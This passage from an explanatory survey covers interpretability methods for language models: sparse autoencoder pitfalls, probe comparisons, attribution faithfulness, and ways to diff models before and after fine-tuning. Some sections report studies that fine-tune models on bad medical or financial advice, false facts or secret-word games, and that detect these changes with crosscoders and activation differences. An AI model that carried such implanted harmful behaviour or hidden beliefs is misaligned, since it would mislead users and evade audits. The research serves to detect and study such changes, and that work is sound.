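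The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using too many features, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. In the original design, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$ is the sum of the activations, and penalising this sum also makes the activations too small. For example, if the best reconstruction needs an activation of 3 and $\alpha = 1$, minimising $(3-z)^2 + z$ gives 2.5. A newer design, TopK, avoids this by keeping only the $k$ largest activations.

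In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) trained a TopK autoencoder on a BERT model fine-tuned to sort news articles by topic. The autoencoder had 6,144 features, only eight of which could be active for each token. One feature responded to sports statistics, and the model correctly labelled most of the articles that activated it as "sports".

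### What a good reconstruction can hide

The loss used to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not require a feature to match a human concept or to affect the model's output. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four SAE designs on artificial data whose true features they knew. According to the conference abstract, three of the four recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, although their reconstructions captured about 71% of the variation in the data.

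The penalty can also leave a general feature inactive where it should apply. Suppose "written rating" and "low score" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and the hidden state at "3" is their sum. With one feature for each direction, both activations are 1 and the total penalty is $2\alpha$. A single feature pointing halfway between them reconstructs the same state with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$ and a penalty of about $1.41\alpha$. Training therefore favours a special feature for "3", and the "written rating" feature stays inactive there.

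Researchers call this absorption. In a related problem, splitting, one concept is spread over several narrower features. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies and concludes that an inactive feature doesn't show that the information is missing.

Reconstruction error can distort experiments too. Suppose a classifier's logit difference is −3 on the original hidden state, −1 on the reconstruction, and 0 when the reconstruction also omits the "low score" feature. Comparing the original with the edited reconstruction suggests that the feature has an effect of 3, but removing it accounts for only 1, and reconstruction error accounts for the other 2. Lamsiyah and colleagues give an edit that leaves the reconstruction error unchanged, $h' = h + W_{\text{dec}}(z' - z)$, where $z$ holds the original feature activations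 and $z'$ the edited ones.

Common quality measures may not reveal these problems. Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions with feature directions or activation patterns fixed at random. The random versions scored about as well as the fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap and colleagues (2026) randomised the language model instead, and SAEs trained on it still got similar scores for automatically written labels. A high average label score therefore can't show that an SAE found something the model learned.

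### Features that change with the seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the features of two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if its directions were close. On Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per SAE, only 30% were shared, compared with 42% on the much smaller Pythia 160M. Across nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of one SAE's features appeared in none of the others. Some of these unmatched features had accurate labels, such as abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. One SAE therefore gives an incomplete list of the interpretable features that could be found.

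Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, and on average a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Their SAEs were smaller than the one on Llama, which may explain part of the difference, since Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between larger SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues also compared only decoder directions, while Paulo and Belrose required encoder directions to match too.

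Hiding the features that recurred in almost every run damaged GPT-2's next-token predictions far more than hiding four times as many of the features that almost never recurred. The unstable features mostly responded to surface details such as word fragments and punctuation. As a group, they covered much the same part of the space in every run, but each run divided it up differently. Training several SAEs and keeping the recurring features is a sensible precaution, though a recurring feature can still be mislabelled.

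### Comparisons with simple probes

If SAE features correspond to a model's concepts, a probe that uses a few of them should learn well from limited or messy data. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, using hidden states from Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they picked the probe with the best validation performance, first from five ordinary methods and then with SAE probes added to the options. With plenty of clean data, they picked an SAE probe on 14 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance. SAE probes didn't help on average with few examples or unbalanced classes, and they did no better than logistic regression when some training labels were wrong.

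Probes built on SAE features often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts. One probe was meant to detect the phrase "living room", but one of its eight features responded to materials for scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature improved the result slightly. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) tested a newer design on the same 113 datasets and found only marginal gains over older SAEs.

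Lamsiyah and colleagues trace part of the disagreement in this literature to the choice of baseline. Some studies that favour SAEs compare SAE classifiers with probes that see only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues gave ordinary probes information from every token, the apparent advantage of SAEs shrank.

These comparisons are fair when researchers already know what to look for. An SAE may still help researchers who don't, by revealing a feature that nobody thought to label.

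### Features in fine-tuned classifiers

Kerrigan and colleagues built a tool for this kind of exploration. It can rank features by how often the articles that activate them receive a particular wrong label, such as "business" for an article about technology. Five doctoral students found the rankings helpful, but some doubted the SAE's quality because certain features had no clear meaning or behaved unpredictably on test sentences. The rankings show only that a feature and an error occur together.

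*Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan et al., 2025) measures the effect of removing a feature in classifiers for news topics, film reviews, offensive tweets and tweet sentiment. Its method, ClassifSAE, trains an SAE together with a small classifier that must reproduce the language model's labels from a subset of the features. It also penalises features that are active on too many texts. The paper compares ClassifSAE with a standard SAE and with HI-Concept, a method trained to find concepts that change the output. Each method extracted 20 concepts, and the table shows averages over the four tasks.

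| Model and method | Labels preserved by the reconstruction | Labels flipped by removing an active concept | Similarity of texts sharing a concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, standard SAE | 97.4% | 2.0% | 0.31 |
| BERT, ClassifSAE | 97.7% | 9.9% | 0.45 |
| BERT, HI-Concept | 99.3% | 29.7% | 0.18 |
| GPT-J, standard SAE | 94.5% | 9.0% | 0.15 |
| GPT-J, ClassifSAE | 97.1% | 12.0% | 0.47 |
| GPT-J, HI-Concept | 99.4% | 26.2% | 0.06 |

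HI-Concept's concepts had the largest effect on the label but were the least coherent. Le Bail and colleagues see a trade-off between the two goals. The last column measures coherence imperfectly because it uses a separate model to score how similar whole sentences are. A feature that responded only to "3 out of 10" could score poorly because the reviews containing that phrase discuss very different films.

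The third column counts only texts in which the concept was active. Suppose a feature is active in 2% of reviews and removing it flips the label for half of those reviews. The flip rate is 50% where the feature is active but only 1% over all reviews, so the overall rate would greatly understate the feature's effect where it is active.

### Attribution scores for learned features

Scoring features with SHAP or gradients is faster than running an intervention for every feature. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, checked such scores against interventions. They used GPT-2 Small without fine-tuning, an SAE with 32,768 features and film-review sentences from SST-2. They trained probes to predict sentiment from the SAE features, then explained the probes with SHAP, integrated gradients and a version of gradient times input.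 To measure causal effects, they set a feature to zero (ablation) or increased it (steering) and recorded the change in GPT-2's logit for "wonderful" minus its logit for "awful".

For a probe with one hidden layer, the three methods' rankings of 116 features correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but with the size of the steering effects at only 0.20 to 0.28. Correlations with the direction of the effects ranged from −0.16 to −0.03, none reliably different from zero. The effects of ablating a random 20 of these features did not reliably match any of the three methods either. As with the planted shortcuts, agreement between methods was not evidence that they were right.

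However, the SHAP scores explain the probe, while the interventions test GPT-2. SHAP could describe the probe perfectly and still fail this comparison if the probe relied on features that GPT-2 doesn't use. The result therefore gives more reason to doubt that a probe's attributions explain the language model than to doubt that SHAP describes the probe correctly.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so they knew what had changed. When they added a short clause such as "it was wonderful", SHAP scored 0.79 at ranking the features that changed above the others (guessing gives 0.5). When they deleted a sentiment word, SHAP scored 0.52. They suspect that a deletion spreads small changes over many features.

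### Why an average describes the dataset

People often average local scores over many texts to get a global summary. Suppose a feature responds to "not", adding 0.4 to the "positive" logit in phrases like "not boring" and subtracting 0.4 in phrases like "not good". The table shows the feature's average score in three sets of 100 reviews, all given to the same model.

| "Not boring" | "Not good" | No "not" | Average score | Average size, ignoring sign |
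|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 90 | 0 | −0.32 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 5 | 90 | 0 | 0.04 |

In the first set, the feature affects every review, but its average is zero because the positive and negative scores cancel. In the second, the average makes the feature look like evidence for a negative label. The model is the same in both cases, so the averages differ only because the reviews do. Averaging the absolute scores prevents the cancellation but loses the direction of the effect, and the result still depends on how often "not" appears.

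Averaging feature scores over many sentences can help identify features that tend to matter but still give the wrong direction for their effect on a particular prediction. Xie and Al-Moubayed compared scores for individual sentences with scores averaged over 2,000 sentences, looking only at features active in the sentence. For the probe with a hidden layer, the sentence's own SHAP scores had a correlation of 0.09 with the direction of the ablation effects, while the averaged scores had a correlation of −0.44. The averaged scores correlated better with the size of the effects, at 0.37 compared with 0.08 for the sentence's own scores.

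A developer can separate the two effects of "not" by taking one average over phrases like "not boring" and another over phrases like "not good", but someone first has to notice that the feature behaves differently in the two contexts.

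## How can we see what fine-tuning changed?

Suppose developers discover that their finished review classifier depends on the written rating. They can fix this by changing the training reviews if fine-tuning created the dependence, but they may need another remedy if the pretrained model already had it. Ciaperoni and colleagues point out that explaining only the finished model can't show which of the two happened.

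For a decoder, developers can compare logits. Suppose they fine-tune a Llama model on rated reviews. They run two versions of our review, one with the "3" and one with an "8", through the model before and after fine-tuning. For each run, they subtract the logit of "negative" from the logit of "positive". They repeat this with a control model, fine-tuned in the same way on reviews without ratings.

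| Model | With "3" | With "8" | Effect of the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | −1.0 | +1.0 | 2.0 |
| Fine-tuned on rated reviews | −3.0 | +2.0 | 5.0 |
| Fine-tuned on reviews without ratings | −1.5 | +1.0 | 2.5 |

Of the finished model's effect of 5.0, 2.0 was there before fine-tuning. Another 0.5 appears even without ratings in the training data, perhaps because fine-tuning makes the model more confident in general. That leaves 2.5 for the ratings. Someone who tested only the finished model might conclude that it learned the whole effect from the rated reviews.

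Any comparison of models to see what fine-tuning changed needs four things: the same inputs for every model, a measured change in behaviour, a control for the drift that any training causes, and an intervention to test what produces the behaviour.

### Bad medical advice and a placebo

Ciaperoni and colleagues made this kind of comparison using instruction-tuned models that they fine-tuned with LoRA adapters on bad medical advice. Their main results come from a small Qwen model with half a billion parameters. On 93 prompts describing urgent symptoms, the original model recommended urgent care 29% of the time. Fine-tuning lowered this rate by between 8.6 and 29.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval). A "placebo" model, fine-tuned in the same way on correct medical advice, showed no significant change, so the drop came from the bad advice rather than from medical training in general.

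They then used integrated gradients to explain the answers to one prompt. In the fine-tuned model, "headache" had the highest score. Subtracting the original model's scores showed that "mild" had gained the most, and this result held for three different training seeds.

Subtracting the base model's attributions from the fine-tuned model's can mislead. Suppose fine-tuning doubles every logit, so that the score for "3" rises from 1.0 to 2.0 and the score for "bored" rises from 0.4 to 0.8. The larger increase for "3" suggests that the model now gives the rating relatively more weight, but it still weighs the two words in the same proportion. The two models may also write different answers, and then their scores explain different texts. Ciaperoni and colleagues describe the differences in attribution as correlational.

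To test whether the hidden states cause the changed behaviour, the researchers copied them from the original model into the fine-tuned one at every step of the answer. They used the third-to-last layer, where the two models differed most. This raised the fine-tuned model's rate of recommending urgent care by 11.8 points. Copying in the opposite direction lowered the original model's rate by 18.3 points, while copying an early layer's state had no significant effect. So by the third-to-last layer, the hidden states carry much of the changed behaviour. The experiment doesn't show that the change happened in that layer, because its state includes the effects of all the layers before it.

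In a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on both models' hidden states, eight of the 20 features whose activation changed most had become weaker after fine-tuning. None of these eight was among the fine-tuned model's 20 most active features, so a developer who inspected only that model would have missed what fine-tuning suppressed.

### What fine-tuning did to BERT

BERT has no label logits before fine-tuning, so researchers compare its hidden states. In an early study, *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT separately for three tasks: natural language inference (the MNLI dataset), answering questions about a passage (SQuAD), and dependency parsing (working out which word each word attaches to). They then trained edge probes on the pretrained model and on each fine-tuned one. The table gives the F1 score for the pretrained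 model and the change after fine-tuning, in points.

| Property | Pretrained BERT | Word vectors only | MNLI | SQuAD | Parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.5 | −9.0 | −0.2 | −1.5 | −0.2 |
| Type of phrase | 84.4 | −24.1 | −2.2 | +0.1 | +4.4 |
| Grammatical relation | 95.5 | −15.6 | −0.5 | −2.5 | +0.2 |
| Semantic role (who did what to whom) | 92.9 | −13.6 | −0.4 | −2.9 | −0.5 |
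| Relation between two entities | 79.5 | −20.7 | −0.8 | −0.4 | −2.5 |

Merchant and colleagues tested eight properties on three models, and 23 of the 24 scores moved by less than 3 points. They call the changes comparable to the variation between fine-tuning runs, which was about 0.7 points. That is true of most changes but not the largest, such as the 2.9-point drop on semantic roles after SQuAD training. Still, fine-tuning had clearly not erased BERT's grammar. Models fine-tuned for inference often rely on shortcuts such as word overlap, but the probes suggest that they still encode syntax that their predictions don't use.

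To measure change beyond the probed properties, Merchant and colleagues used representational similarity analysis. They ran the same text through two models and picked 5,000 tokens. Within each model, they calculated the cosine similarity between the hidden states of every pair of tokens, and then they correlated the two sets of similarities:

$$\text{RSA} = \text{corr}_{i<j}\bigl(\cos(h_i, h_j),\ \cos(h'_i, h'_j)\bigr)$$

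Here $h_i$ is token $i$'s hidden state in the pretrained model and $h'_i$ is its hidden state in the fine-tuned one. Each similarity compares two states from the same model, so a change of coordinates doesn't count as a difference. If fine-tuning rotated every state in a two-dimensional space by 90°, each token's old and new states would have a cosine similarity of 0, but the RSA score would be 1.

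On Wikipedia sentences, the three models changed to different depths. The MNLI model still had a similarity of 0.84 to the pretrained model at its second-to-last layer. The SQuAD model resembled the pretrained model up to layer 7 and then diverged steeply, while the parsing model began to diverge at layer 4 or 5. The MNLI and SQuAD models changed much more on text from their own datasets than on Wikipedia, so a comparison on unrelated text can understate the effect of fine-tuning.

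RSA can't show whether a task needs these changes, so Merchant and colleagues also restricted fine-tuning. In one experiment, they froze the lower layers at their pretrained values and trained only the layers above. MNLI accuracy held up as long as the last two layers could change. SQuAD performance dropped when three or fewer layers could change, and parsing got worse with fewer layers frozen. In another experiment, they removed upper layers before fine-tuning. Three layers were enough for comparable performance on MNLI and five on SQuAD, but parsing needed more. These results show how much of the network has to change, which may be less than ordinary fine-tuning changes.

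### Old probes on new models

Merchant and colleagues trained new probes for each model, so their scores show whether information survived fine-tuning but not whether the model still encodes it in the same way. *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing* (Zhao, Dufter and colleagues, 2020) tested both, using probes that predicted a word's meaning class in context, such as whether "Apple" is a company or a food. At layer 11 of pretrained BERT, the probes scored 0.835. After fine-tuning for part-of-speech tagging, the same probes scored 0.072, but newly trained ones reached 0.735. Most of the information was still there, in a form that the old probes couldn't decode.

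Fine-tuning for sentiment or paraphrase detection did less damage to the old probes than fine-tuning for tagging, probably because those two tasks train the model only through the start token, while tagging trains it through every word.

Probes trained before fine-tuning can transfer far better in decoders. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained linear probes on four pretrained Llama and Qwen models to detect harmful requests. He then applied them unchanged to two successors of each model: the developer's instruction-tuned version and a distilled version, which DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning written by its stronger R1 model.

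The probes scored 0.878 to 0.931 on the pretrained models, on a ranking scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1. On the successors, these scores changed by −0.011 to +0.027, but the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one turned by 17° to 35°.

A probe can still work after such a rotation because it measures only one direction. Suppose the average safe and unsafe prompts differ by (2, 0) in the pretrained model and by (2, 1.15) in its successor. The direction between them has turned by about 30°, but the gap along the first coordinate is still 2, so a probe that measures only that coordinate is unaffected. If the rotation were the only change and both groups of prompts formed round clouds of the same size, the fraction of the separation a probe kept would equal the cosine of the angle, or 87% at 30°. In the distilled models, the probes kept 88% to 98%, more than their angles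 predicted in all four cases. Part of the rotation is therefore probably in directions that don't affect the probe.

Tsatsos also measured 38 control directions based on labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How". Distillation rotated them by similar amounts, so the rotation is not evidence that distillation specifically changed how the models represent harm.

A transferred probe also keeps its original flaws. The prompts used for training deliberately put alarming words in safe requests too, and on these prompts the probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20. On prompts from other sources, the probes led by only 0.03 to 0.20 and flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. Tsatsos did not test whether the models use the information the probes detect.

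The contrast with the part-of-speech model may come from how much each model's task changed. A distilled decoder still predicts the next token, while the tagging model had to turn each word's final state into a grammatical label. This is only a guess, because the two studies also differ in model sizes, layers and properties.

Other research mostly supports Merchant and colleagues' broad picture. Tsatsos cites two 2024 studies that traced particular computations through fine-tuning. Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning makes a small addition to existing capabilities, and Prakash and colleagues found that the same components track the properties of objects before and after fine-tuning, but more strongly afterward. However, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) found that some training methods give chat models a distinct mechanism for refusing requests, so fine-tuning can preserve most of a model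 and still substantially change the part that a safety audit examines.

### Wrong labels and random seeds

A new random seed also changes the model, so a comparison needs to establish how much difference is normal. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) does this when comparing models fine-tuned on clean data with models fine-tuned on data containing wrong labels, typing errors or grammatical errors.

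Its main measure of similarity is linear CKA (centred kernel alignment), which Ciaperoni and colleagues also used to choose a layer. Let $H$ and $H'$ be the two models' hidden states at one layer, with one row per text and each column's average subtracted. Then

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert H'^\top H\rVert_F^2}{\lVert H^\top H\rVert_F\,\lVert H'^\top H'\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Like RSA, CKA ignores rotations, and a score of 1 means that the texts have the same arrangement in both models.

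Clean models trained with different seeds had a CKA of at least 0.890. Training with wrong labels lowered it to between 0.11 and 0.42, a far larger drop than changing the seed caused. Later layers usually changed more than early ones, while attention patterns changed little. Wrong labels were also the only fault that consistently hurt performance. With 40% of the sentiment labels flipped, accuracy fell from 91% to 76% for GPT-2 and from 94% to 58% for a small Qwen model, whereas typing errors made almost no difference.

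Fine-tuning changed hidden states even on reviews whose predicted label stayed the same. At the Qwen model's final layer, CKA was 0.612 on these reviews and 0.260 on reviews whose label changed. A low CKA therefore doesn't show that the model's behaviour changed.

CKA can also stay high when fine-tuning makes an important change. Suppose a hidden state has two uncorrelated coordinates: a review's topic, with variance 100, and its rating, with variance 1. If fine-tuning sets the rating coordinate to zero, CKA is still 0.99995, although a probe could no longer recover the rating.

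The effect of noisy labels can also depend on the random seed. When the study fine-tuned Llama 2 on the data with 40% flipped labels using three more seeds, the models reached 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2% accuracy. A comparison based on only one of these models could have shown no harm, moderate harm or a collapse in accuracy.

### One dictionary for two models

Similarity scores measure how much a model changed, but not what changed. We can't reliably find unexpected changes by training an SAE on each checkpoint and looking for features that appear in only one. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), which follows features through pretraining, points out that separately trained SAEs learn separate feature spaces, so their features can't be compared directly. Paulo and Belrose found that even two SAEs trained on the same model share only some of their features, so the comparison could suggest thousands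 of "new" features when fine-tuning had changed nothing.

Using the pretrained model's SAE for both checkpoints avoids this problem but may miss what fine-tuning added. Tsatsos cites a 2026 study by Galichin and colleagues in which such SAEs reconstructed chat models' hidden states 7% to 8% worse.

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced an alternative called a crosscoder, which learns one list of features for both models. In a common version, the researcher runs the same text through both models and collects a pair of hidden states for each token, $x$ from the pretrained model and $x'$ from the fine-tuned one. The crosscoder encodes both, averages the results, keeps the largest activations in a batch of tokens and reconstructs each state with a separate decoder:

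$$z = \text{BatchTopK}\Bigl(\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(W_e x + W'_e x'\bigr)\Bigr), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d\, z, \qquad \hat{x}' = W'_d\, z$$

Each feature $i$ has one activation but two decoder vectors, $d_i$ for the pretrained model and $d'_i$ for the fine-tuned one. If only the fine-tuned model represents the feature, $d_i$ should be close to zero. Researchers measure this with the relative decoder norm:

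$$R_i = \frac{\lVert d'_i\rVert}{\lVert d_i\rVert + \lVert d'_i\rVert}$$

If a feature's two vectors both have length 1, $R_i$ is 0.5 and the feature counts as shared. If their lengths are 0.05 and 0.95, $R_i$ is 0.95 and the feature appears to belong to the fine-tuned model. $R_i$ depends only on length, so a feature can score 0.5 even if its two vectors point in different directions and affect the two models differently.

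Researchers also have to choose cutoffs for sorting features into groups. Comparisons of pretrained and fine-tuned models usually produce three distinct groups. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) found no such groups when it compared a mixture-of-experts model with an ordinary one, and used cutoffs of 0.3 and 0.7.

### Features that only look new

Early crosscoders limited the number of active features by penalizing each feature's activation multiplied by the combined length of its two decoder vectors. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) identified two ways this kind of penalty can make a shared concept look new.

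The first is shrinkage. Suppose a concept has a strength of 3 in the fine-tuned model and 0.4 in the pretrained one. With the activation fixed at 1 and a penalty weight of 1, training chooses decoder lengths $w'$ and $w$ to minimise

$$(3-w')^2 + (0.4-w)^2 + w' + w$$

The best lengths are $w' = 2.5$ and $w = 0$, because leaving out the weaker version gives a lower loss than representing it. The relative decoder norm is then 1, so the concept looks entirely new, although the pretrained model already had it. Without the penalty, the norm would be 0.88.

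The second is decoupling, in which a concept that both models have ends up as separate features. One shared feature with two decoder vectors of length 1 has a penalty of 2. Two features, each with one vector of length 1 and one of length 0, have the same total penalty. The penalty therefore doesn't favor the shared feature, and the split can look as if fine-tuning removed one concept and added another. BatchTopK discourages this by limiting how many features can be active, since splitting the concept would require two active features instead of one.

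Even genuine model-specific features can be hard to interpret. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, reports that these features tend to be active on many tokens and to respond to several unrelated things.

### Crosscoders for small changes

A crosscoder can also miss real differences. Training favours shared features because a feature that helps to reconstruct both models reduces the error for each. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) demonstrated this on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 2.5% of them exclusive to each model. Every design they tested learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones. Their own design reserves some features for each model by fixing the other model's decoder vectors for those features at zero. It found more of the exclusive concepts but usually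 also produced more false ones. They developed it to compare models with different architectures, such as Llama and Qwen.

The problem is worse after narrow fine-tuning, such as training a model to believe a few false facts. The change may affect few tokens and contribute little to the reconstruction error. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore train some of the features to predict the difference between the two hidden states:

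$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \bigl\lVert (x' - x) - (W'_d - W_d)\,z_\Delta \bigr\rVert^2$$

Here $z_\Delta$ is the list of activations with the features reserved for shared concepts set to zero, so those features can't account for the difference. The training text includes each model's answers to general prompts, because they reflect what fine-tuning changed.

The Delta-Crosscoder paper tested its method on ten narrowly fine-tuned models. A feature counted as a success only if adding or subtracting its direction changed the model's behaviour in the expected way and the texts that activated it most fit the fine-tuning. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, and an earlier design with reserved shared features succeeded on six. Ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four or five (the paper's counts differ).

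One of the ten models had learned false facts about baking. The original model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but it agreed with the claim when the researchers added the feature's direction to its hidden states. The direction can therefore produce the false belief, but it may have supplied that belief rather than activated one already present in the original model.

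Kassem and colleagues report no "false positives" on the ten models, but they count a model as a false positive when a method finds no working feature, which is a miss. They tested for false differences separately by comparing two identical copies of Llama. The relative decoder norms of the non-shared features all stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method found none. This test is easy to pass because identical models give identical hidden states. A placebo like the one Ciaperoni and colleagues trained would show whether the method can distinguish an important change from ordinary drift.

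### Reading the difference directly

Narrow fine-tuning can leave traces that are visible without a crosscoder. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, simply subtracted one model's hidden states from the other's. They ran 10,000 ordinary texts, unrelated to the fine-tuning, through both models and averaged the difference at the middle layer for each of the first five tokens:

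$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl(h'_{j}(n) - h_{j}(n)\bigr)$$

Here $j$ is the token's position and $n$ is the text. They interpreted the five resulting vectors in two ways. For a token readout, they used Patchscope, which gives the model a prompt that repeats one token after another, inserts the scaled difference at the last position and records which tokens the model predicts next. For steering, they added the scaled difference to the fine-tuned model's hidden states at every position while it answered unrelated prompts.

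They tested 33 fine-tuned versions of seven models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents. Six had been trained on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, which also made them misbehave on other subjects. Six had learned to give hints about a secret word without revealing it. The last had learned to prefer cats from training only on sequences of numbers.

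At the most informative position, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens in the token readouts were relevant to the fine-tuning. The readout for a model trained on risky financial advice included "stocks", "investments" and "high". When the researchers steered this model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it promoted high-growth stocks. The readout for the model trained on numbers included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

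Minder and colleagues did not want to rely on their own interpretation, so they gave the readouts and steered answers to an agent based on GPT-5, without telling it what the fine-tuning was about. The agent could also send a limited number of prompts to both models. It then described the purpose of the fine-tuning, and another language model graded the description from 1 to 5. A comparison agent did not receive any information from activation differences but could send more prompts.

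| Agent | Prompts allowed | Broad purpose identified (grade 2 or more) | Specific details identified (grade 4 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without activation differences | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The activation differences more than doubled the success rate at identifying the broad purpose. For specific details, the paper reports a success rate over 30 times higher, but the ratio is that large because the comparison agent almost never succeeded. Even the better agent got the details right for fewer than a third of the models. The comparison agent did well on the secret-word models, whose answers made it obvious that they were playing a game.

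The trace was strong enough for the agent to use even in a harder comparison. For some of the models trained on false facts, the researchers subtracted the hidden states of the original pretrained model, which had not had any chat training. The difference then also included everything chat training had changed, but the agent did about as well as before.

### Why the trace is so strong

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can lower its loss by representing "baking" all the time, whatever the input. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's hidden state that lies along $\bar\delta$ with the corresponding part from the original model:

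$$\tilde{h} = P h + (I - P)\,h', \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^\top}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2}$$

If the constant signal helps only with the training documents, removing it should make predictions worse on those documents and better on other text. This happened for a Qwen and a Llama model. For a small Gemma model, predictions on the training documents also got worse, but the effect on other text was no larger than for control directions.

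Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened the trace. Minder and colleagues used a fixed set of 40,000 documents containing false facts and added up to 80,000 ordinary ones. Even 4,000 ordinary documents reduced the trace substantially, and with 40,000 of each type, the agents on average no longer identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning. The models, most noticeably a small Llama model, also learned the false facts less well, which may explain part of the reduction. Some relevant tokens remained in the Qwen readouts even with 80,000 ordinary documents.

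The method works best on models trained on a single subject. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace after ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, and weaker traces in models adapted to a broader field. They warn against treating narrowly fine-tuned models as realistic substitutes for broadly trained ones. The same caution applies to Delta-Crosscoder, because Kassem and colleagues tested it on the same four kinds of model.

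A classifier trained only on film reviews is also narrow, so its activation differences might well reveal words such as "film" or "review". They would be less likely to reveal a reliance on ratings, because averaging over unrelated text isolates what fine-tuning adds to every input, and a shortcut based on ratings would matter only when a rating is present. To find the shortcut, the developers would need to swap "3" for "8" in rated reviews, average the resulting change in activations for each model, and subtract the pretrained model's average change from the fine-tuned model's.

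## Do explanations help people predict or correct a model?

A developer who already suspects that a classifier relies on the rating can easily test this by swapping "3" for "8". Explanations would be more useful if they also helped people find faults they didn't suspect, or predict the classifier's output on new inputs. Automatic faithfulness tests can't show whether explanations help in these ways, because people may misread or forget an accurate explanation.

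### Simulatability and leaked answers

A model is simulatable if a person can predict its outputs on new inputs. Researchers measure how much explanations help by comparing people's accuracy with and without them. For example, if people correctly guess a classifier's label for 62% of new reviews without explanations and 70% with them, the gain is 8 percentage points. A guess is correct if it matches the model's label, even when that label is wrong. If the classifier labels a glowing review "negative", the correct guess is "negative".

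This test fails if the explanation gives away the answer. LIME's display can include the predicted probability, and a written explanation such as "the reviewer hated the plot" nearly states the label. People could then score perfectly without learning anything about the model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which trains a second model instead of people to make the predictions, avoids written explanations for this reason.

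*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) used two designs that prevent such leaks. In forward simulation, people study explained examples and then predict the model's output on different texts without explanations. In counterfactual simulation, people see a text with the model's output and an explanation, then predict the output for an edited version of the text. Hase and Bansal also chose examples half of which the model got right, so people couldn't succeed by guessing the true label.

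### Early studies with classifiers

Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 predictions of two models' outputs from 32 students. One model was an older recurrent network that classified film-review sentences, and the other was a small network that predicted income from census records. On the reviews, the five explanation methods changed the students' accuracy by between −1.9 and +3.8 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The study was too small to rule out a useful effect, since the 95% confidence interval for LIME ran from about −9 to +11 points.

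Two results were statistically significant. LIME raised people's accuracy on the census records by 11 points, and explanations that showed a similar training example raised their accuracy on counterfactual tests by 10 points. But Hase and Bansal reported 20 such comparisons on overlapping data, and about one in 20 would be significant by chance even if no method worked.

An accurate explanation may not help people predict a model's output. The network labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and a method called Anchor explained this with a rule that depended on the word "bittersweet". In an edited version of the sentence, "teary" replaced "bittersweet", so the rule no longer applied and gave people no basis for a prediction. People also did not reliably make better predictions with explanations they rated more highly.

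In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021), 173 crowd workers, about 25 per group, saw hotel reviews that a BERT model had classified as genuine or fake. They guessed the model's label, then edited the review to lower the model's confidence without changing the opinion expressed. They could see the confidence change as they typed. Highlights appeared after the guess on the 20 training reviews, but not on the 10 test reviews.

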